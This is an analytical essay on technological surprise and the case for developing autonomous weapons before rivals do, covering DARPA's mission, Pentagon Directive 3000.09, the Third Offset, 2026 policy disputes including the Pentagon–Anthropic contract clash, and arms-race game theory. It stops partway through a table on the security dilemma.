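# Technological surprise and the case for funding autonomous weapons before rivals do

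## Sputnik, DARPA and the meaning of technological surprise

Technological surprise, in military planning, is a rival's new weapon, or new use of a known one, that a military is unprepared for and that changes the odds in a conflict. Some governments run research agencies to guard against it. The model for these is the American Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky, long-range weapons research outside the armed services' ordinary purchasing. The argument for such agencies is that a country that develops new weapons early is harder for a rival to surprise. Officials and analysts now apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Whether the reasoning holds depends on when expecting a rival to develop a weapon is a good enough reason to speed up one's own. The answer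 depends on the kind of surprise expected and on how much a weapon must do by itself to count as autonomous.

### Sputnik and the founding of ARPA

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. According to DARPA's short history *The Sputnik Surprise*, it was common knowledge that both superpowers were preparing satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific collaboration that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. But many Americans had never imagined that the Soviet Union would launch one first. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, later recalled "the profound shock" of realising that another nation might overtake the United States in technology.

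*The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019) treats Sputnik as a modest technical achievement with an enormous political effect. The rocket that launched it mattered more, because it showed that the Soviet Union could build missiles able to carry nuclear weapons to the continental United States. President Eisenhower and his advisers concluded that the existing system of military research had failed to respond to the Soviet threat. On 7 February 1958 the administration set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to keep the country ahead in military technology and to prevent surprise. "Defense" was added to the agency's name in 1972, making it DARPA.

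ARPA began with three assignments: space, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests. It soon lost the first to NASA, the new civilian space agency, and its missile defence work passed to the Army in 1967. The test-detection programme, VELA, developed satellites and seismic sensors that could pick up nuclear explosions, and its monitoring supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. ARPA was founded out of fear of a Soviet lead, but within five years it was funding tools for arms control as well as weapons.

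### How the agency works

A DARPA programme starts when a programme manager persuades an office director, and then the agency's director, to fund an idea. The idea can be unproven, but it must promise to make a large difference if it works. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so the manager funds researchers in universities, private companies and defence contractors, often with competing approaches, and chooses among them as results come in. Each programme is temporary and has a goal, which can range from showing that an idea is technically feasible to demonstrating a military capability. The agency then moves on. Eberhardt Rechtin, a former director, held that a project with little or no risk of failure is development rather than research.

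In ordinary weapons purchasing, an armed service states a requirement and a programme sets out to meet it. *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, the National Academies' report of a 2009 symposium, estimates that this takes about 20 years for a major new system. DARPA, by contrast, deliberately works on needs that no service has written down.

The drawback of this freedom appears at the end of a programme, when nobody in the services has asked for the result. Bonvillian and colleagues write that prospective users dislike risk, and either press DARPA to keep refining the idea or delay and ignore it. People in the field call the gap between demonstration and use the "valley of death". After DARPA decided it had shown enough with uncrewed aircraft, it took more than a decade and special attention from the Secretary of Defense's office to bring them into use. Staying longer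 with each project would have a drawback too. Herbert York, ARPA's first chief scientist, thought the agency would never have got to the Internet if it had kept the space programme.

A successful demonstration therefore gives troops nothing until a service fields the weapon (supplies it to them in useful numbers). This limits the claim that research prevents surprise, because some surprises come from the fielding of a weapon rather than the science behind it.

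### Kinds of surprise

The 2009 symposium found no standard definition of technology surprise, so its sponsor, the Defense Warning Office of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, supplied one that distinguishes four types. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of the US Army's research, adopted the same four types. The stealth example below comes from the 2026 study, and the other examples come from the 2009 report.

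| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Breakthrough | Scientists or engineers make a major and rare advance | American stealth aircraft, a secret project of the 1970s, could evade Soviet radar |
| 2. Revealed secret work | A rival's hidden progress comes to light | At the end of the Cold War the United States learned that the Soviet Union had never stopped making biological agents, as it had pledged to do |
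| 3. Faster progress | A rival advances in a known technology sooner than others expected | North Korea's nuclear programme in the 2000s |
| 4. New use | Someone puts available technology to an unforeseen purpose | Insurgents in Iraq made improvised bombs more lethal |

Sputnik fits the third type best because the technology was no secret, but the Americans misjudged the date. The Defense Science Board (2009), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, says such misjudgements recur partly because American planners often assume that rivals get weapons to troops as slowly as the United States does.

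Research does not remedy all four kinds of surprise equally well. The 2026 committee thought investment in science and technology particularly suited to breakthroughs and faster-than-expected progress. A hidden programme is mainly a problem for intelligence services, and a new use of old equipment may require no technical expertise. In the stealth case, the United States caused the surprise, as it usually did in the decades after the First World War by the committee's account. Research meant to prevent surprise can look much like research meant to cause it, and a rival has little means of telling them apart.

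The 2026 study's best historical argument for early research comes from Michael Handel, a scholar of naval strategy. During the Second World War, German engineers tested strips of metal foil that confuse radar. Their superiors stopped the work because they feared the British would learn of it and devise a counter, but the British then used foil against German radar. Handel concluded that it is wiser to assume the enemy has the same knowledge than to hold back research, testing and production. The case supports research and testing, since a military that understands a device can prepare for it. It gives weaker support for production, because more German foil would not have made German radar harder to confuse.

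The Defense Science Board sorted surprises by how much warning there had been. "Known" surprises are those the United States should have seen coming but failed to prepare for. The Board put nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites in this group. "Surprising" surprises are those somebody might have anticipated, but only as one of hundreds or thousands of possibilities, too many for any country to pursue. In both groups, the Board blamed a failure to decide which warnings to act on more than a lack of imagination.

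Its remedy was a procedure that starts with analysis rather than with building the rival's weapon first. Analysts would scan the possibilities, pick the few most worrying, and study those in depth, if necessary by running experiments or building a prototype of what the adversary might have. They would then compare the result with existing US forces. A separate team would compare possible responses only if those forces proved inadequate, and senior leaders would then choose among them. Under this scheme, autonomous weapons are a known surprise, since governments have discussed them in United Nations meetings for more than a decade, but it is still uncertain how capable they will be, and when.

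### Autonomous weapons by degree

The Department of Defense sets out its rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can stop but does not have to direct. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank potential targets and steer itself to the selected one, as long as a person chooses the target.

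Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging weapons policy at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, from October 2026, that autonomy is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. The degree is how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and attacking targets, and it depends on both the technology and the choices of the people using it. Much of the technology is old. The Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in defensive guns, which the Pentagon fielded in the 1980s, can detect incoming threats and fire at them faster than any human. Horowitz told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

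If that is right, a rival's possession of autonomous weapons has not been news for about forty years. A surprise could still come from a weapon that can choose among more kinds of target, over a wider area and for longer, without supervision. A warning about a rival's programme is of little use to a planner until it includes some estimate of what kinds of target the weapon can choose among, and how widely and how long it can operate unsupervised.

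Treating autonomy as a matter of degree has a drawback, because a law or treaty needs a line somewhere. The directive itself has to draw one to decide which weapons senior officials review. Horowitz and Kahn also exclude software that recommends targets to commanders from the scale, reasoning that people still decide what to attack and with which weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) raises a doubt about that boundary, because autonomy may in future lie mainly in a network of linked machines, which a definition based on individual weapons would miss.

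A missile that homes in on radar signals ranks low on the scale. As Horowitz describes it, a pilot who believes an enemy radar is a legitimate target fires the missile, which flies a certain distance, switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, but the directive classes such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures that make the seeker likely to find only the target they chose.

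Loitering munitions, drones with a warhead that can stay in the air until a target appears, span most of the scale. The operator of an early American Switchblade 600 did nearly all the flying and gave up control only for the final dive, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, detects and attacks radars on its own, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It homes on the same kind of signal as the pilot's missile, but no person has a particular radar in mind. The V2U, which Russia sent into action in February 2025, is higher still on the scale and can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets with no operator involved. That report rests on Ukrainian intelligence, and Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, from March 2026, held that no weapon in use in the Ukraine war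 was yet fully autonomous.

A drone swarm is the hardest to place. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups under a single operator. The company has advertised that operator as a supervisor, which would make the swarm an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But its chief executive said in 2023 that a person still makes the final call on each attack, and a swarm run that way is semi-autonomous. Because the drones are the same in either case, a military could move such a swarm up the scale by changing its orders, and a rival might not notice until the fighting started.

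Even the orders may not settle the matter. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive lets an operator select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a target group, but not a whole class of target, such as every tank of one model. It gives no guidance on whether drones that hunt the scattered tanks one by one are still attacking the group the commander chose.

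### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording is deliberately vague because the right level varies with the setting. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, in discussing the 2012 version, that this phrase never appears in Pentagon policy.

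The directive controls autonomous weapons mainly through two reviews. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. Before development, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or ask for instructions. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for test results under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and for evidence that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it acts in unintended ways.

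Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack, such as the Navy's close-in guns. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for any other weapon in cases of urgent military need. An official convinced that a rival was about to field something new would have an obvious reason to ask for that waiver.

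Horowitz, who was then in charge of the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover early science and technology research (Breaking Defense, 2023). Formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and reduced its main risks. DARPA can therefore study an autonomous weapon as a hedge, without a decision to build it, and the directive's senior reviewers have no say until someone proposes formal development. The rules for the later stages are under revision. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military use of AI, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

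## The argument in the agencies' own words

George Heilmeier, an engineer who directed DARPA in the mid-1970s, gave one of the fullest early statements of the case for developing new weapons first. His 1976 article opened *Technological Surprise*, an issue of the US Air Force's professional journal, Air University Review. Heilmeier thought that the side that causes a surprise is usually quicker to see what a technology can do and more decisive in using it, and rarely has the technology all to itself. In the Second World War, for example, the Germans turned an ordinary anti-aircraft gun on tanks. In the October War of 1973, Arab forces used anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles that proved more effective than the Americans had expected.

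Heilmeier listed seven steps that a free society could take to prevent surprise:

1. Keep the technological initiative by getting to new technology first.
2. Get intelligence quickly to people who can assess it correctly and act on it.
3. Develop several options at once, so that no single surprise cancels out a vital capability. His example was the American nuclear force of missiles, bombers and submarines.
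4. Prepare ways to respond in good order. American electronic-warfare specialists had done this with the SA-6, an anti-aircraft missile used in the 1973 war, and quickly worked out how to counter it.
5. Build flexible tactics and doctrine into training and testing.
6. Bring technologists and commanders together, for instance in a contest where commanders compete to find the most imaginative tactics for five or ten new concepts.
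7. Keep defence scientists in close touch with colleagues in industry and universities.

Only the first step requires a country to be ahead of its rival. Heilmeier's reason for it was that evidence about a rival's work is fragmentary, and people who have done similar work can make more sense of it. An analyst who sees an odd antenna in a photograph of a test range will learn more from it if engineers at home have built one. This is a good reason for research, but it no longer applies once the engineers understand the device. It is also weaker when a rival takes a different approach. Heilmeier admitted that the Soviet Union was spending heavily in several fields, such as high-pressure physics, for reasons the Americans did not understand.

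At the end of the article he went further, arguing that a free society competing with a secretive one was at an inherent disadvantage and so had to get there first: "We do not have a choice." Americans openly debated the features of aircraft such as the F-15 and the B-1 before they could affect the military balance, so the United States could hardly surprise anyone. He also expected future wars to be so short that the first battle might be the last, with no time to mobilise factories. That claim extends the argument from researching weapons to fielding them, because understanding a weapon is little help if the war ends before anyone can build a counter to it.

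Donald Rumsfeld, then the defence secretary, set an earlier stopping point. In a statement printed with the article, he called for research and exploratory development on new technologies, but also for the strength to refuse production if the resulting systems were inefficient, which amounts to a hedge. Heilmeier's point about openness raises a difficulty that neither man addressed. If a rival can read about American weapons years before they enter service, American research gives that rival both a warning and ideas.

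In 1987 Michael Handel proposed the rule that a military should assume the enemy knows as much as it does. His reason, in a passage the National Academies quote, is that the logic of science is universal, so more than one side will develop any feasible and important weapon at about the same time. The rule is prudent when evidence is thin and the response is cheap. But the assumption stays the same whatever the intelligence services find, so a planner who follows the rule will never discover a reason to slow down. The rule also makes it too easy to infer what a rival will do from what it knows. Germany, for example, had foil that could confuse radar but decided to shelve it.

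### From preventing surprise to creating it

DARPA has changed its account of its mission several times, turning the creation of surprise from a later addition into the founding aim. *Strategic Vision*, a 2009 DARPA web page, says the original mission was to prevent technological surprise and had since evolved to include creating surprise for adversaries. *New Director Details Elements of DARPA's Future Success*, an article from the Pentagon's media service, DVIDS, reports that Arati Prabhakar, who became director in 2012, put creation first and said that both halves had been the core mission "then and now". In *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker*, Walker (2018) told a House subcommittee that DARPA traced back to a commitment by President Eisenhower that the United States would be "the initiator" of such surprise.

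In November 2024, a DARPA page gave the agency's mission as creating and preventing strategic surprise. A later version, from after Stephen Winchell became director in May 2025, gives only "To create technological surprise for U.S. national security." Further down, it still refers to prevention, describing DARPA as the nation's commitment never again to face a surprise like Sputnik. Winchell told naval college graduates in April 2026 that the purpose was to "dominate future battlefields", according to DVIDS's *DARPA director addresses U.S. Naval War College, Naval Postgraduate School alumni* (2026).

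The change matters because an agency that tries to prevent surprise can stop once American engineers understand a weapon and the services can counter it. A rival who then builds the weapon no longer surprises them, and the United States may not need one of its own. An agency that seeks advantage has no such stopping point, because it has to regain the lead every time a rival catches up.

The pursuit of advantage also does not depend on what a rival is expected to build. DARPA could try to surprise a country that has no autonomous weapons programme. An official who wants a weapon for the advantage it brings, but defends it as insurance against a rival, is giving a reason that did not affect the decision. Two countries can both prevent surprise, but whenever one creates a surprise, the other has failed to prevent it. American success in creating surprise therefore gives Chinese and Russian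 planners the same motive for early research that Sputnik gave the Americans.

Heilmeier had thought the new aim close to impossible for an open society. America's stealth aircraft soon proved him wrong.

### The Third Offset and the commission on AI

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became the Third Offset Strategy in November 2014, and his deputy, Robert Work, became its chief advocate. An offset strategy uses better technology, and new ways of organising forces around it, to make up for a rival's strengths without matching its forces tank for tank. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he identified two earlier ones, based on battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision-guided weapons in the 1970s. The third would rest on artificial intelligence and autonomy. In a talk covered by Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he said the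 strategy's core was a hypothesis that these technologies would lead to a new era of humans and machines working and fighting together.

The plan had five parts. Learning machines would spot warning signs in masses of data and respond to cyberattacks. Other software would help commanders make decisions. Wearable electronics and similar aids would help troops in combat. Crewed and uncrewed vehicles would operate as teams. The fifth part was a new type of weapon, linked by a network and hardened against jamming and hacking. Work first described these weapons as "semi-autonomous", but called them "autonomous weapons" when he listed the five parts again a few minutes later.

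Work gave several reasons for thinking that rivals were already pursuing autonomy. China was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, had said that a fully robotic unit able to conduct operations independently might be possible in the near future. Work also hypothesized that authoritarian governments do not trust their people and will naturally prefer full automation. As evidence, he said that Soviet planners had intended to fully automate their system for finding and striking targets. These reasons made Russian and Chinese interest in autonomy plausible, but they did not show that either country was building a weapon that would choose its own targets.

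Work did not argue for copying what he expected of US rivals, and said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force. He made an exception for attacks too fast for a person to handle, and pointed to Israel's Iron Dome, which automatically selects which incoming rockets to ignore. On another occasion, according to the NZ Herald, he said, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine." That went further than Directive 3000.09 requires.

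Surprise played a smaller part in Work's case than one might expect. He said the Pentagon was "not surprised" that its lead in guided weapons was shrinking, since its strategist Andrew Marshall had predicted it in 1993. He did not promise a long lead in autonomy, because artificial intelligence came from commercial companies and would be available to everybody. In the 1970s, by contrast, the Americans had judged, correctly in his view, that the Soviet Union could not follow them into advanced information technology. Work was content to have "fast followers" as long as the United States was a fast leader, and he wanted the first money spent on wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test whether the five parts were sound.

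Under the plan, the Pentagon would reveal some capabilities to deter rivals and conceal others for use in war. Work wanted competitors to wonder what was "behind the black curtain". This secrecy is hard to reconcile with the hope of avoiding an arms race, because rivals may well assume the worst, in line with Handel's rule.

Work later became vice chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up and former Google head Eric Schmidt led. In its 2021 final report, which includes *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It saw little evidence that competitors had procedures as rigorous as the Pentagon's for making such weapons safe and lawful, and it thought nobody could yet verify an arms control agreement on military AI by technical means. It wrote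 that any commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones" (quoted in The Next Web, 2021).

These are reasons not to sign a ban, but a country can stay out of a treaty without speeding up, so the case for speed needs separate support. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* objected that the commissioners had gone straight from distrusting a treaty to racing ahead, with a promise to do it ethically. The commission itself warned, as Just Security noted, that failures, unforeseen interactions between opposing systems and the pace of fighting could escalate a conflict before anyone had time to calm it.

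The commission was also more hopeful about promises on nuclear weapons. It urged the United States, Russia and China each to pledge that only humans would authorise a nuclear strike. Nobody could verify such pledges, but the commission thought they could still help with what it called a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to take a step that leaves both worse off if both take it. Countries confident that others were not building risky launch systems would have less reason to build their own. The same reasoning could apply to some autonomous weapons, but less strongly, because a state may gain a good deal in ordinary combat from letting machines choose targets, which would give it more reason to cheat.

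### Hegseth's directive, Michael's testimony and the Anthropic dispute

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to speed up its use of AI. He wrote in the strategy (Department of War, 2026) that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He told officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI systems do not do quite what people intend. He wanted troops to have the newest models within 30 days of public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. That could include the reviews in Directive 3000.09, though Hegseth did not mention them.

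The public part of the strategy doesn't name a rival country or describe a rival's weapon, though its classified annexes may do both. Even so, the reasoning is very different from that of 1976. Heilmeier wanted to be first so that Americans could interpret what little they knew about Soviet work, whereas Hegseth's case for speed depends only on there being a race. His central claim compares two risks, but he gave no estimate of either.

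In May, Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees DARPA, said his task was to guarantee American troops "a decisive and overwhelming advantage in any domain of warfare" (Michael, *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, 2026). Five days later, Senator Joni Ernst asked him whether the rules on autonomous weapons were keeping up with the Pentagon's fast-growing spending on them. He answered that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", partly because the technology could do more and partly because of "what is possible by the adversary" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026).

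His examples were machines that find and destroy sea mines, a need he drew from the recent fighting with Iran, and a space-based interceptor that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. They make a good case for autonomy against threats that are very fast or too dangerous for people to approach. But a mine or a hypersonic missile can pose such a threat without being autonomous, so the examples do not show that the United States needs a weapon that hunts its own targets because China may have one.

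Elissa Slotkin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed that the United States was in a race it had to win. She rejected Chinese misconduct as a reason to have "no rules", and recalled that the United States had begun arms control talks with a Soviet Union it did not trust. She had introduced a bill to keep a human involved in life-and-death decisions. Carson, Steinhauser and Beall (2026) asked Congress for similar limits in June, in *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*. They used the rivals' programmes as a reason for the limits, warning of uncontrolled escalation as adversaries developed their own autonomous systems.

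Calls to update the directive have different aims. The White House ordered a revision in June as part of a push for speed. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would also require an update, but to extend the directive's limits to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company, disagreed over who may set such limits. In his January strategy, Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Good Morning America reported that Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a penalty it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Hegseth called Anthropic's stance "fundamentally incompatible with American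 principles". Anthropic complained that the Pentagon had paired "new language framed as compromise" with legalese.

Michael described the restrictions more broadly, telling the senators that the contract barred the Pentagon from using Anthropic's models to manage battles, develop weapons, direct interceptions or target an enemy's military infrastructure. Senator Gary Peters replied that those limits had not been public, and Michael promised to try to show him the contract. The government's position was inconsistent. The White House overruled the Pentagon's designation for a contract with the National Security Agency, according to The Cipher Brief, and the revised contract left out the "any lawful use" wording.

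Michael also brought China into this dispute. He told the Senate hearing that the Chinese Communist Party could direct its AI industry to build whatever it wanted, and that Washington had to "get on a better page" with American companies. This made China's power over its own firms a reason for American firms to attach fewer conditions.

### Five premises

None of these officials set out the whole argument in one place, but put together their statements depend on five premises:

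1. Rivals will probably build the weapon whatever the United States does.
2. Being surprised by it would be very costly.
3. Early research lowers that cost.
4. American research does little to provoke rivals into building the weapon, or to equip them to build it.
5. No safer alternative, such as a treaty or better defences, would do as well.

Officials have argued mainly that surprise is dangerous and early research is valuable. In Heilmeier's example of the SA-6, specialists limited the damage from a weapon they had not built first. To support the claim that rivals will build autonomous weapons anyway, officials rely on Handel's universal logic of science, on rivals' spending and speeches, and on the commercial origin of AI. Wider access to commercial technology makes a rival more likely to build the weapon, but it also shortens any American lead.

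The agencies say very little about provoking rivals, and Work's history of guided weapons suggests that they should say more. He says an American demonstration of these weapons in 1977 badly shook the Soviet military and helped to end the Cold War. But by 2015 at least two large states were spending heavily to match American guided weapons, and the technology had spread to Iran and was within reach of Hezbollah. Rivals might have built such weapons without the American example, and Work thought the decades of superiority were well worth having. Still, the Third Offset was modeled on an effort that ended with rivals catching up.

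The arguments against alternatives are mostly arguments against a global ban. They leave out limits on particular weapons or targets, and most of Heilmeier's list. Better intelligence, flexible training and a practised response to surprise would all help against a rival's autonomous weapon without creating another one. Officials who want to go beyond research also have to show a stronger form of the claim about cost, that a military surprised by the weapon would have no time to field a counter.

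### From "they will" to "we may"

If all five premises are true, they show that starting early is useful, but a useful act can still be wrong. A common defence is that "it makes no difference whether or not I do it", for example because someone else will do it if I refuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper. He judged acts largely by their consequences and thought the excuse could hold where refusing would change nothing. But he also thought people were too quick to believe that refusing would change nothing, because they overlook the example they set and ignore harms too small to notice individually.

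Glover illustrated the second mistake with a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover contrasted his own approach with a stricter view, taken from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that a person should refuse to take part in a wrong even if it will happen anyway.

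The excuse that refusing makes no difference suits a scientist or a company better than a state. If one engineer turns down a job on a weapon and another takes it, the same weapon gets built. Michael made a similar point when he told senators that seven other companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without AI, though it may have affected what other companies asked for and what Congress noticed. States do not replace one another in this way. If China and the United States both build autonomous weapons, there are two arsenals instead of one, so American officials cannot say that their choice makes no difference. They have to argue that a world with both arsenals is safer or more just than a world with only the rival's, which brings the argument back to deterrence and provocation.

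Some opponents think autonomous weapons are wrong whoever has them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty against them, holds that without human control no one can judge whether an attack is proportionate or assign blame for war crimes. If that is right, the fact that a rival has the weapons does not justify acquiring them, just as an enemy killing prisoners does not justify killing prisoners in return. *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reports Work's reply that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people and so reduce casualties, and that it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, answered that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races".

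Work's reply is serious, but it does not concern rivals. If autonomous weapons do spare civilians, that is a reason to have them even if no other country does. If they do not, a Chinese weapon will not make an American one any safer for civilians. Because Work called the claim a hypothesis, it is a reason to test the weapons before fielding them. On blame, the commission answered that properly designed and tested weapons can comply with the laws of war provided a human commander or operator authorises their use. That identifies somebody to hold responsible, but it does not settle whether a commander can fairly answer for a particular attack that the weapon selected hours later.

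A rival's weapon changes what is permissible in one kind of case, when an attack comes too fast for people to stop. A government that refuses to use a machine then leaves its own troops and civilians undefended. Work's exception for Iron Dome rests on this reasoning, and so does Michael's interceptor. The reasoning justifies a defence against the rival's weapon, but it justifies a matching weapon for attack only if the threat of one would deter the rival when defences could not.

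### Official statements as evidence

Most of these statements come from people who had a programme to defend. Heilmeier ended his article by asking for resources, and Walker and Michael were testifying about budget requests. They may still have been right, and they had seen intelligence that outsiders had not. Their statements are good evidence of the reasons officials give and how those reasons change, but weaker evidence of what the agencies do, since DARPA could rewrite its mission statement without changing any of its projects.

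Public statements are even weaker evidence of what rivals intend. Work quoted Gerasimov's remark about robotic units as a sign of Russian plans, but a Russian general has the same reasons as an American official to exaggerate, ask for money and worry an opponent. A planner in Moscow could have read Work's speech, including the reference to a black curtain, as a sign of American plans. Only internal records could show whether either country would have held back if the other had, and governments seldom open those until the race is over.

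## What models of arms races say about building first

Game theorists make up for the missing records by asking what a sensible government would do, given its goals and its beliefs about its rival. In the simplest model, two countries each decide whether to build a weapon or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one country's payoff for each outcome in two versions of the game. Higher numbers are better, and the rival's payoffs follow the same pattern.

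| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Only this country builds | 4 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival builds | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, building is best whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, building brings a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if the rival builds, building brings 2 instead of 1. Both countries therefore build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Reassurance does not help, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still build.

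The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a rabbit. The political scientist Robert Jervis applied it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to countries that would all prefer a world without the weapons. In this game, building is a country's best choice only if its rival builds. Two countries can therefore both hold back indefinitely if they trust each other, but will both build if they don't. With the numbers in the table, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to build.

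That threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only country without the weapon. If the lowest payoff in the stag hunt is −5 instead of 1, the threshold falls from one half to one eighth. Jervis thought this fear of being exploited did more than anything else to drive countries to arm. A country that can absorb a surprise does not have to guess what its rival will do, because it can wait and respond. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed the United States could absorb one, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Heilmeier's warning that the first battle might be the last fits the supporters' view. Work's remark that rivals could follow quickly into autonomy suggests that the United States could absorb a surprise, since it could presumably follow quickly too.

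Which game fits autonomous weapons depends on whether a government would rather be their only owner or have nobody own them. An official who wants the weapon purely as insurance would prefer that nobody had it, as in the stag hunt, and should be willing to stop if the rival verifiably stopped. An agency whose mission is to create surprise would rather be the only owner, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*, a 2015 article by one of the drafters of an open letter calling for a ban, found in Work's speeches a fear about "relative gains", meaning the American lead over others. Countries that care only about their lead get nothing from mutual restraint, so this fear can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

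Even a prisoner's dilemma can lead to restraint if the countries expect to play it many times. A country that secretly builds gains one point in that round, then loses one point in every later round if the rival builds in response. For this reason Jervis treated the repeated game as similar to the stag hunt. But the rival has to notice the cheating, and there have to be later rounds, which there may not be if Heilmeier was right about very short wars.

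Analysts can also prejudge the matter by leaving out a possible outcome. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured the railway. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the possibility of neither side building. An official who assumes that rivals will build autonomous weapons anyway also leaves out the possibility that neither side builds.

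### The security dilemma

Both games assume that a country knows what its rival's choice means, but in practice it often cannot tell. Jervis described the resulting problem as the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they arm in turn. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Even if British ministers honestly said they meant no harm, this did little to reassure the countries within reach of the fleet.

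Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* contrasted two accounts of how rivalries between states go wrong. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) summarises the first, the spiral model, as one in which states that want only security fuel competition and damage their relations by arming against each other. In the second, the deterrence model, at least one state wants to expand and treats the other's restraint as weakness, so war comes when the other arms too little or too late.

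The two models call for opposite policies, but the same evidence can often support either. If China starts a swarm programme after the United States does, it may be acting out of fear, or it may have planned the programme all along and be using the American one as an excuse. Robert Work leaned towards the deterrence model when he suggested that authoritarian governments would naturally prefer full automation, because that preference would not depend on American actions. Handel's rule that the enemy knows as much as you do doesn't help to choose between the models, since it concerns what a rival can build rather than why. A rival may also be both ambitious and afraid, in which case American weapons would both deter and provoke it.

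Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two factors, which together produce four situations. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence, which he judged partly by how much a country must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second is whether a rival can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence.

| | Attack and defence look alike | Attack and defence look different |
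|---|---|---|
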